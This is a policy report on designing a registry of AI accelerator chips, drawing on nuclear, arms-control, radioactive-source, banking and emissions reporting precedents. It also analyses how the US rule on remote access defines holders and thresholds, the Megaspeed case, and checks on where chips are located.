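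Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes how these countries account for their material. Each country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", drawn so that operators can measure the material that crosses the boundary and take inventory of the material inside. Most facilities are a single area. A large plant may have several, and a country can group places that use only small amounts of material into one.

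The plant's operator prepares the reports and the national authority forwards them to the IAEA. When material enters or leaves an area, the country must file an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of that month, so it has until 30 April to report a shipment made on 1 March. Moving material within an area requires no report. Operators also periodically take stock of everything in the area. Within 30 days of each stocktake, the country must send a list of what the operator found and a material balance report, which compares the stock with the accounts.

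The comparison uses two formulas:

book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

Suppose a reactor fuel plant receives a uranium delivery that the supplier recorded as 500 kilograms, but the plant's own scales show 498. The plant must enter the supplier's figure first and then report the difference as a correction.

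| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Previous physical inventory | 1,000 |
| Delivery, by the supplier's figure | +500 |
| Correction after weighing | −2 |
| Shipments to customers | −480 |
| Book inventory | 1,018 |
| Current physical inventory | 1,015 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

The three missing kilograms do not show that anyone stole uranium. A plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always find a difference between its records and its measured stock, because measurements are inexact and some material stays in the pipes. The IAEA treats this difference as an estimate of how much someone might have been able to take. The agency's rule of thumb is that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and a large plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year could lose track of that much through a measurement error of 0.1%.

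Chips are easier to account for because they are separate items, like sealed fuel rods. According to the handbook, the difference between the recorded and counted totals for such items should normally be zero. If a data hall had 5,000 accelerators at the last count and has since received 1,200 and shipped 900, it should have 5,300. A count of 5,290 means that ten are missing or someone made a mistake.

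This check works only if someone physically counts the chips. An operator could instead calculate the stock by subtracting departures from arrivals, and the result would match the records however many chips had disappeared. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness. The sender and the receiver both report a shipment, so the two reports can be compared, as they could be in a linked chip registry, but only one operator reports on material that stays where it is. The IAEA therefore sends its own inspectors to verify the stock, and uses seals and cameras as a further check.

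Some countries sell nuclear material only if the buyer's government agrees to account for it separately, report on it regularly and give notice when it moves. The buyer's government then has to track the same uranium by supplier as well as by the area where it is held. Similarly, Malaysia could list all accelerators by data center and mark those that came with American conditions. The mark would show which government had a continuing interest in a chip, but not which company owned it.

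### Tanks listed by unit and by base

In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, other armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty led to the destruction of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023). Its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required each country to list its weapons twice.

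One list was organized by military unit and gave each unit's weapon count and peacetime location, with coordinates. The other was organized by declared site and gave the number of weapons at each site, broken down by unit. It also had to include equipment at the site that belonged to a unit based elsewhere, and to name that unit.

Suppose a regiment with 90 tanks shares its base with 12 tanks that belong to a regiment in another town. Inspectors who had only the list of units would expect to find 90 tanks and would count 102. With the site list, they would expect 102 and know which regiment the other 12 belonged to. This is the same information as the middle of the table for Companies A and B, and the treaty's members exchanged it for decades without listing any tank's serial number. They didn't need serial numbers because the treaty limited how many tanks a country had, regardless of which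 ones they were.

The lists also covered weapons outside active service, including those in storage and those awaiting scrapping or export. A chip registry needs the same rule for accelerators in warehouses.

Every December the countries exchanged complete lists, valid for 1 January. Between exchanges, a country had to report within five days if a unit's holdings in any category had changed by 10% or more since the last exchange, and to give 42 days' notice of a permanent reorganization. The regiment with 90 tanks could therefore lose eight without its country having to report it until December. A 10% rule would be too loose for export control, because Company A, which has 10,000 H100s, could send away 999 without reporting it. That is more than the 758 at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply.

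Russia stopped taking part long before the treaty collapsed. It had signed an updated version in 1999, which the NATO countries refused to ratify while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Giveh and Kimball report that Russia suspended its transparency commitments along with the original treaty in 2007. In 2015 it said it would stop attending the treaty's consultative group, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). It formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, by which time the other members had gone 16 years without the Russian data they had been promised.

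The United States and its NATO allies suspended their obligations a month later. Sullivan (2023) justified this in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* by citing a "fundamental change of circumstances", which international law recognizes as a ground for suspending a treaty. The treaty still formally exists, and members may continue to exchange data voluntarily. A separate agreement, the Vienna Document, also provides for data exchanges and inspections among a wider group of countries.

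### Missiles with their own numbers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, few enough for the two governments to keep a file on each one. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. An earlier treaty, START, had required identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers, which are the hardest to track. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to START, defines an identifier as a production number that is never repeated. The country that owned the missile applied the number with its own technology, so the other side had to trust the label until inspectors could read it.

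The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the two governments also shared a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and sent each other notices to keep it current. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the forms for these notices, one of which has spaces for the item's unique identifier, the facility and its coordinates, the change in the number of items, the new total and the date. A single notice could therefore update both the missile's file and the base's total. The operator of a data center could use almost the same form to report the arrival of 500 accelerators, with a list of serial numbers attached.

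Each country could then send inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes ten of these as short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The other eight were to places that held only non-deployed weapons.

Checking ten randomly chosen missiles in a year would have had about a 65% chance of finding a violation if one Russian missile in ten had carried too many warheads, but a chance below 10% if only one in a hundred had. The United States could accept this because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance, and because both countries also watched each other with satellites. A violation rate of one in a hundred matters more with chips, because 1% of a company's 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough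 to pass the EU's training threshold in about four months.

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, Russia stopped sending notifications and carrying out the verification provisions, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors. Both countries still said they would keep to the numerical limits, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* recalls. For the treaty's last three years, they exchanged no data to show whether either was observing those limits.

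Russia offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, again without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that month that the two countries were not negotiating a replacement.

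In both treaties, data exchange was among the first things to stop when relations worsened. A worldwide chip registry of the kind Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would face the same risk, and losing updates would do more damage. Missile silos don't move and are visible in satellite images, so old data about them is still useful. A list of accelerators three years out of date would omit the newest and fastest ones.

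### Radioactive sources: a report by the next business day

A national registry can rely on the law instead of another country's goodwill. Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the National Source Tracking System for the more dangerous radioactive sources, such as those used to treat cancer and inspect welds. It tracks cobalt-60 sources of 0.3 terabecquerels (300 billion atomic decays a second) or more.

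A company or hospital needs a license to have such a source. It must report making, transferring, receiving, taking apart or disposing of one by the end of the next business day. The report gives the source's manufacturer, model and serial number, how radioactive it is, and, for a transfer, the license numbers of both parties. The sender must also estimate when the source will arrive, so officials can notice if the recipient doesn't report receiving it. Every January, each licensee compares the sources it has with the system's records and corrects any errors.

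This system is the most like a chip registry of those in this section, because its objects have serial numbers and many private owners, who buy and sell them across the country. Its rules also show that a next-day reporting deadline is practical for ordinary businesses, whereas chip exporters report monthly under the American rule of November 2026.

The system has two gaps that would matter for chips. A licensee does not have to report taking a source to a temporary job site, such as a pipeline under construction, so the record shows who is responsible for the source but not always where it is. The system also omits sources below the threshold. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up shell companies, forged licenses and bought smaller sources from two vendors. Combined, the sources would have been dangerous enough to qualify for tracking,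 though neither purchase was on its own. A chip buyer could split purchases in the same way to stay below a threshold, usually without needing to forge a license.

### Two sets of figures for the same banks

The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, publishes two series on international lending. Its locational statistics count loans by the country where the lending office is. Its consolidated statistics count them by the country where the lending bank has its headquarters, and leave out lending between offices of the same bank.

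Suppose the London branch of a German bank lends $100 million to a company in Brazil, with money it has borrowed from its head office in Frankfurt.

| Loan | Locational statistics | Consolidated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| London branch to the Brazilian company | $100 million, reported by Britain | $100 million, reported by Germany |
| Frankfurt head office to the London branch | $100 million, reported by Germany | Not counted |
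| Total | $200 million | $100 million |

Both totals are correct. The money crossed a border twice, but the German bank can lose only $100 million if the Brazilian company fails to repay. Central bankers need the locational figure to follow flows between countries and the consolidated figure to judge which country's banks are in danger.

Some questions require records by both owner and location. In 2009 Patrick McGuire and Goetz von Peter, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, studied why European banks had run short of dollars in the financial crisis. The consolidated figures covered each country's banks worldwide but did not divide their loans by currency, while the locational figures recorded currencies but counted each office separately. By combining the two series, they estimated that European banks had needed at least $1 trillion in short-term dollar funding by mid-2007.

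National chip totals would similarly depend on whether chips were counted by location or by owner. If an American company owned 6,000 H100s in Johor, they would count toward Malaysia's total by location and America's total by ownership. Officials would have to remember that this difference was not an error, and that adding one country's total by location to another's total by ownership could count the same chips twice.

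The banking statistics also record the borrower's country. The equivalent for chips would be the country of the customer who uses them over a network, which neither the owner nor the location reveals. Banks report to their own central banks, which send only totals to Basel to protect the banks' customers. Similar totals for chips would be good enough for measuring how much computing power one country's companies have in another, but not for finding 500 missing chips.

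### Factories with their parent companies attached

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected data since 2010 from several thousand power stations, factories and other large sites. Most must report if they emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The program is indexed by location, but each facility must also name its highest-level American parent companies and give the percentage each owned on 31 December.

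An analyst can use the ownership percentages to divide a jointly owned plant's emissions among its owners. If two companies own 60% and 40% of a plant that emits 100,000 tons, the analyst can assign 60,000 tons to one and 40,000 to the other, then add up each company's share of emissions across all its plants. A chip registry could divide a joint venture's accelerators in the same way.

But the company totals leave out every plant below the threshold, so a company with many small plants can escape reporting, like the earlier firm with 900 H100s at each of twenty sites. The field for parent companies also covers only those in the United States, so if a factory in Ohio belongs to a Japanese group, its report names the group's highest American company. That may be enough for climate policy, but it would be useless for American export controls, which depend on where the ultimate parent has its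 headquarters. A legislature that wanted to copy the field for chips would have to make companies report the whole chain of ownership.

The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the program, proposed in September 2025 to abolish most of it. Almost every type of facility would stop reporting after the data for 2024, and most of the oil and gas industry would not have to report again until the data for 2034. The agency argued that no statute required it to collect most of the information. The proposal shows that a registry is vulnerable if it rests on an agency's rule. The abandoned reports on large American clusters would have rested on such a rule. If Congress required the reports by law, a new administration would have more trouble ending them.

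### Which methods would work for chips

Independent counts did the most to make these records believable. A government could have falsified both of its lists of tanks as easily as one. The lists were useful because inspectors could arrive at a base and count the tanks. The same was true of the nuclear accounts. The emissions program and the banking statistics do not use foreign inspectors, but the companies and governments that report to them usually have less to gain from lying than a country hiding weapons.

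Serial numbers were essential only for identifying individual objects. Governments counted tanks well enough without them. A compute registry could begin with counts by owner and site, and add serial numbers as new chips leave the factory. Officials would need serial numbers to trace a smuggled chip to its last lawful buyer.

Inspection rights are harder to copy. Inspectors who counted tanks and missiles visited state property, and the government that had signed the treaty could order its soldiers to let them in. Most accelerators belong to companies, which often keep them in other companies' buildings and may have promised their customers confidentiality. A government that wants inspections has to give inspectors a legal right of entry at home and negotiate for it abroad. Even the IAEA, as Ansari points out, works only with the consent of the countries it inspects, and it cannot enforce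 its rules on its own.

The number of chips is also a problem, more for inspectors than for the database. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START in twelve years, or about 2,000 a year. If there were ten million registered chips and each changed owner or site once every five years, there would be two million changes a year, and inspectors could follow up only a small sample of them.

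Customs officers also couldn't detect AI accelerators with the instruments they use for nuclear material. Ansari notes that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas an accelerator gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. Officers would have to rely on the paperwork unless they opened the crate.

The greatest difference is that people can use chips from a distance. A tank threatens only places it can reach, and someone who wants to make a bomb from declared uranium has to remove it or process it somewhere. But a blacklisted company can train a model from another country on an accelerator in Johor whose location, owner and serial number all match the registry. Inspectors who counted every chip in the building would find nothing wrong. To identify the customer, they would need the cloud provider's account records, just as a central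 bank has to get a borrower's location from the lender.

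## Who counts as the holder when owner, operator and user differ

One company may own a set of accelerators, another may operate them, and a third may use them. A law that requires "the owner" to register can then produce several different entries for the same chips. Inspectors who counted tanks and missiles seldom had to ask whose they were, because the army that owned them usually also kept and used them.

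### Six roles in one Texas data center

One example is a data center in Denton, Texas. The city owns the land and leases it to Core Scientific, which built the site to mine bitcoin and has been converting it to house accelerators, according to the company's securities filings. Core Scientific's tenant, CoreWeave, installs and runs the chips and sells the computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the customer would be OpenAI.

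Legal title to the chips is harder to trace. CoreWeave usually buys accelerators through subsidiaries formed for particular loans, and one of these probably owns the chips in Denton. An outsider would struggle to find out which one, because CoreWeave redacts site names from its public loan documents, as it did in May 2026.

| Role | Party in Denton |
|---|---|
| Landowner | City of Denton |
| Building owner | Core Scientific |
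| Tenant | CoreWeave |
| Chip owner | Probably a CoreWeave financing subsidiary |
| Operator of the chips | CoreWeave |
| Remote user | OpenAI |

If the law required the data center's owner to register, the entry would be under Core Scientific, which owns none of CoreWeave's accelerators. If it required the chips' owner to register, the entry would be under a CoreWeave subsidiary little known outside the company and its lenders. Officials who grouped subsidiaries under their ultimate parent would list CoreWeave, and those who wanted to know who could train a model there would list OpenAI. If the law did not define "holder", two companies might declare the same chips, or each might assume that another had done so.

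A takeover can also change who ultimately owns the building without affecting the chips. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October. If they had approved it, the building's owner and the chips' operator would have had the same ultimate parent, and officials could no longer have used the landlord as an independent source for the number of chips in the building.

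### Title and possession

Title is the easiest test to apply to an ordinary purchase, because a company can prove it with an invoice or a contract, but leases complicate it. Suppose a bank buys 1,000 H100s and leases them to an AI company for five years, after which the company may keep them for $1. The bank has title on paper. But if the company cannot end the lease early, the arrangement is a loan secured on the chips under the Uniform Commercial Code, and the company is their owner. Officials would therefore register the bank if they relied on the contract's wording, but the company if they followed American commercial law.

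The legal owner may also know little about the chips. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, was arranging to rent Nvidia chips from a separate company, which would buy them with about $20 billion from investors and lenders. Such a company can own a large cluster without employing anyone who could find a particular server. If it had to register the chips, it could only repeat the locations and serial numbers that xAI gave it.

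Identifying who possesses the hardware gives officials someone who can let them in, but a shared building may have two such parties. In Denton, Core Scientific controls the building and CoreWeave has its servers inside. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 avoids choosing between them by applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

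A broad definition of "holder" works less well for a registry than for a prohibition. Prosecutors can enforce a prohibition against whichever party broke it, but a registration duty that falls on every party needs a further rule about who files.

### Operational control and the 2025 authorizations

The operator decides which software runs on the chips and which customers may use them. It knows more than the landlord or the financing company, so it is a good choice to file reports. But the operator may not notice if the financing company sells the chips to another lender, because the servers keep running in the same racks.

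Companies can also divide operational control. A landlord's guards may decide who enters the data hall (physical security), while a cloud company holds the administrator passwords (logical security). The guards could stop someone from carrying out a server, but they could not tell when a new customer logged in.

In January 2025, US officials revised a program that let approved data centers receive accelerators without a license for each shipment, splitting its authorization in two. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that they did this because different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the chips, provide logical security and have access to the computing power.

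The "universal" authorization let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build in most of the world. The "national" one let other companies build in specified places up to a specified size, unless they were headquartered in a country under an American arms embargo. The two authorizations therefore sorted applicants mainly by nationality, and neither indicated whether a company owned the chips, guarded them or used them.

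The conditions also relied on ownership. A company with the universal authorization had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. According to a copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile, the count included chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

Suppose such a group ran 100,000 chips, with 70,000 in the approved countries and 30,000 elsewhere. If it owned them all, its share in the approved countries would be 70%, which is too low. If an unrelated financing company instead owned 10,000 of the chips elsewhere and leased them to the group, the group would own only 90,000, and its share would rise to 70,000 ÷ 90,000, or about 78%. On a literal reading, the group would then comply, although it ran the same chips in the same buildings. The November 2026 rule abolished the program, according to Holland & Knight.

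### Following ownership to the top

The ultimate parent test classifies a holder by where the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters, regardless of the subsidiaries' names. Its main strength is that a group can't avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary abroad. In May 2026, Commerce's export bureau confirmed that its restrictions on advanced chips cover the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese under these restrictions.

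The American blacklist works differently, because it restricts companies by name. The bureau has suspended a rule that would extend some of these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and it prolonged the suspension in November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). For now, a registry that recorded ultimate parents could show officials which unlisted companies belonged to the same group as a listed one.

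The test becomes uncertain when no company is clearly at the top. A person who owns a cloud provider directly has a home and a nationality but no headquarters. In a joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian company, neither is clearly the parent. A parent may also sell a subsidiary to a friendly buyer and still direct it through contracts or loans.

The November rule tries to close some of these gaps by expecting data centers to check whether persons in the restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight thinks this extends the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and includes companies that individuals in those countries own or control among the restricted customers. Most other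 law firms' summaries define restricted customers only by headquarters and ultimate parent. Until the bureau settles the point, a registry would do better to record both the ultimate parent and any person with control.

Even a perfect record of the chain of ownership covers only the company that holds the chips. An American cloud company with an American parent could rent every chip it owns to somebody else.

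### Section 744.24: counting what the customer can use

Section 744.24 of the US export regulations, part of the November 2026 rule, covers the right to use chips remotely and contains the 12 million TPP threshold. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its accelerators and give restricted companies more computing power than that threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

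The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the data center's size. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 400 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold, because 400 × 15,832 is 6,332,800 TPP. The calculation changes when sites are linked.

| H100s available to restricted companies | TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at one site | 6,332,800 | No |
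| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 for each of two unrelated companies at one site | 6,332,800 per company | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the rule does not plainly settle whether operators must add separate restricted customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

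Law firms differ slightly on what makes two sites linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describe linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, while Katten's summary uses "or" instead of "and". If an operator's two sites only keep backup copies of each other's files, they would probably not be linked under the first wording but might be under the second. A registry would need a record of the network between the sites and what it does, because the owner's name and the two addresses would not settle the question.

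Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator could therefore fall below the threshold by reorganizing its network, without changing the number of chips, their owner or their location.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. At full theoretical speed, a restricted company with 400 H100s could pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations in about 292 days without reaching the American threshold, while one that rented 800 for a single afternoon would exceed the American threshold. Real training runs are slower, but an official interested in training would still need to know how long each rental lasts as well as how many chips it includes.

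An older rule, from 2023, depends on the customer's share of a site's computing power. Commerce's export bureau now interprets it as covering any data center where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total. A Chinese company that rents 400 of a site's 700 H100s has 57%, so this rule could apply even though the rental is only about half of the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A company that rents 1,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s exceeds the new threshold but has only 10% of the total. Officials need to know how much the customer rents to apply either rule, and they also need the site's total capacity to apply the older one.

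Section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States. According to National Law Review, a Chinese company could therefore rent the chips in Denton without a license under this section.

### A transfer in which no chip moves

Suppose a Singapore company owns and runs 1,000 H100s in Johor. It rents all of them to a Japanese film studio in January and, when that contract ends in June, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm. The chips' owner, operator, address and serial numbers stay the same. But the new customer can use 15.8 million TPP, and the regulations, as quoted by WilmerHale, treat a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer within the country. The Singapore company needs a license before it gives the new customer access, but a registry that recorded both owner and location would have nothing to update in June.

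The user can change in less obvious ways too. If the Beijing firm bought the Japanese studio, the customer's name and contract would stay the same, but its ultimate parent would change. The rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains, helps to train or supplies models for a restricted company. If an independent Japanese AI laboratory rented the chips to train a model for the Beijing firm, the Singapore company's customer list would show only the laboratory. To find the real beneficiary, the Singapore company would have to ask the laboratory who its customers are.

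The customer's purpose can also matter. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The same customer with the same 1,000 chips could need a license if it began using some of them to generate text.

Suppliers have a strong reason to ask how a data center screens its customers. If the data center can't or won't give enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must get a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million threshold.

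The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale recalls that the bureau earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed it. If a court found that the bureau lacked this power, a user registry based only on section 744.24 could lose its legal basis, even though the same computing power would still be in use. A legislature that wants such records would therefore be safer requiring them in a separate law.

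### Megaspeed: who controlled it and who used its chips

Both questions can arise about one holder, as with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026. Press coverage that month of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive included details of Megaspeed's ownership and business.

Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole*. It placed billions of dollars' worth of them in data centers across Southeast Asia. Chakraborty, in *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*, traces Megaspeed's origins to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, and describes Megaspeed's former chief executive, a Chinese citizen, as one of its key controllers. The research group C4ADS reviewed corporate records and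 identified her as the controlling shareholder from March 2023, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed has said she left the company in August 2025.

If these accounts are right, a registry could have recorded Megaspeed's nationality in several ways. While a Chinese group owned it, the ultimate parent test would have pointed to China. Once an individual controlled it, officials who looked only for a parent company might have stopped at Singapore. A test of personal control could have pointed to China again, because the Singapore government described the former chief executive as a Hong Kong resident and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A registry would also need the date of each change to determine which nationality applied when Megaspeed bought a particular chip.

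American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get access to restricted chips. That could mean sending the chips to China or letting customers in China use them in Malaysia, and these allegations should be kept separate. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of exports to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about server purchases, but Chakraborty reported in November 2026 that nobody had been charged.

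Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Finding every chip in the company's declared data center would be good evidence against the smuggling claim, but it would not rule out that chips went to China and came back. The census also would not show who had used the chips, so the firm would have to examine customer contracts, payments and login records to find out. The legality of past rentals would partly depend on the bureau's disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

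### Should cloud providers keep a third index?

A user index would list computing power under the customer that can use it. The cloud provider would report, because it signs the contract, sends the bills and controls access. In the Johor example, the change of customer in June would require an update that would not be needed in an owner index or a location index.

Providers already have to collect much of the information. Section 744.24 makes suppliers ask foreign data centers how they screen their customers. A separate American rule of January 2026 on licensed chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the bureau lists of intended remote users. The resulting customer records are scattered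 among suppliers, data centers and license files. A common index would let officials find all of one company's large rentals.

Rentals can change hour by hour, so a log of every login would be useless to most officials and very intrusive. A monthly report of each customer's peak would be enough to check the American threshold. Suppose a customer can use 300 H100s for 27 days of a month and 900 for the other three. Its average of 360 chips, or 5.7 million TPP, is well below the threshold, but its peak of 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, is above it. The provider would report that one peak figure, along with the customer's ultimate parent and the linked sites involved.

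The loss of privacy would depend mostly on the minimum size of an entry. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, so hardly any individuals and few small companies would appear in a registry with that threshold. Those that did appear would still have good reasons to object. A rival that learned of a sudden rise in a developer's rentals could infer that the developer was training a new model, and a drug company's rentals might reveal when a research project had expanded.

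However, a restricted company could stay below a high threshold by splitting its rentals. It could rent 400 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and have 2,000 in total, or 31.7 million TPP, while no provider saw more than 6.3 million. If the customer's own software then joined the five groups into one job, officials might argue that the sites were linked, but the providers might not know. To detect this pattern, the registry would need reports of much smaller rentals. A threshold of 100 H100s would cover customers spending as little as about $1.8 million a year, including many universities and young companies.

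Providers could limit the exposure by reporting only total compute by the country of each customer's ultimate parent company and keeping the customers' names to themselves. Officials could then see that Chinese companies had access to 31.7 million TPP across five providers in Malaysia. Without legal power to obtain the names, they could not tell whether one company had all of it or five companies had a fifth each. For export control, that power would probably be more useful than a permanent central list of every customer, since officials could use it when the totals justified it.

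The harder problem is that only the provider sees most of this information. A landlord can count the servers a tenant moves, but no comparable outsider can count a cloud company's remote customers. A dishonest provider could list a shell company as the customer or report that it was using the chips itself. Officials would then need bank records, informants or access to the provider's computers to prove otherwise. If the allegations against Megaspeed were true, Megaspeed itself would have been responsible for keeping the user index.

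A user index would therefore be most reliable for large, established cloud companies, which also have the most customers with a legitimate interest in confidentiality. That weighs against extending it to every rental. There is a better case for requiring all providers to keep dated customer records and to report large customers automatically, including their ultimate parents and anyone who controls them. Officials investigating a suspicious provider could compare those records with its payments and contracts. A false entry would be an offense even if officials could not prove who had used the chips.

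## How far location data can be trusted

Outsiders can rarely check a cloud provider's customer records, but they have several ways to check where its chips are. An official can compare the holder's declaration with shipping papers, telemetry (readings that server software sends to the chips' manufacturer), the time a chip takes to answer a signal, or what inspectors find in the building.

| Source | What it shows | Precision | When it goes stale | Whose honesty it relies on |
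|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder's declaration | Where the holder claims the chips are | A building, or even a rack | When the chips next move | The holder's |
| Shipping papers | Where a crate was supposed to go | A delivery address | After delivery | The seller's, carrier's and buyer's |
| Telemetry | That a server with the software is running, and roughly where | Depends on how the software works out its position | When the server goes offline | The holder's and the manufacturer's |
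| Timed signal | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known point | Tens to hundreds of kilometers | Within hours, the time it takes to fly a chip abroad | That of whoever runs the timing servers |
| Physical inspection | That a chip was in the building that day | A room | Soon after the inspectors leave | The inspectors' |

### Declarations and shipping papers

The holder's declaration is the most detailed of the five, because an operator knows which rack each server is in, but a dishonest holder can falsify any of it. It is still useful because it commits the holder to a statement that officials can check, and they can punish the holder if it is false.

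Shipping papers come from several companies, so officials can compare the seller's invoice with the carrier's records and the customs entry. But these papers record only the planned journey. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents that named Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the accusation is correct, a registry that copied its locations from those documents would have listed the servers in the wrong country from the start.

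Careless smugglers leave signs in shipping records. The research group C4ADS found high-value chip shipments with no figures for cost, insurance, weight or freight, and with suspiciously round import values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Software could flag such entries, but it would miss smugglers who entered plausible numbers in every field.

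Long supply chains make the paperwork harder to follow, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, each with its own documents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that his company's chips had been smuggled into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported. To supplement the paperwork, US investigators have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). However, a tracker in a crate is of no use once somebody has unpacked the servers.

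### The March 2026 indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with an American server manufacturer with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The defendants allegedly used false documents to hide where the servers were going and set out non-working replicas to satisfy auditors.

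The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion server diversion case in New York. The charges against anyone not convicted remain allegations.

If the prosecutors are right, officials could have had three matching records and still been wrong about where the servers were. The buyer would have declared the servers, the shipping papers would have listed the buyer's address, and the auditors would have counted the right number of machines in the buyer's warehouse. All three records depended on the same company and its accomplices, so even a linked registry would have shown no conflict.

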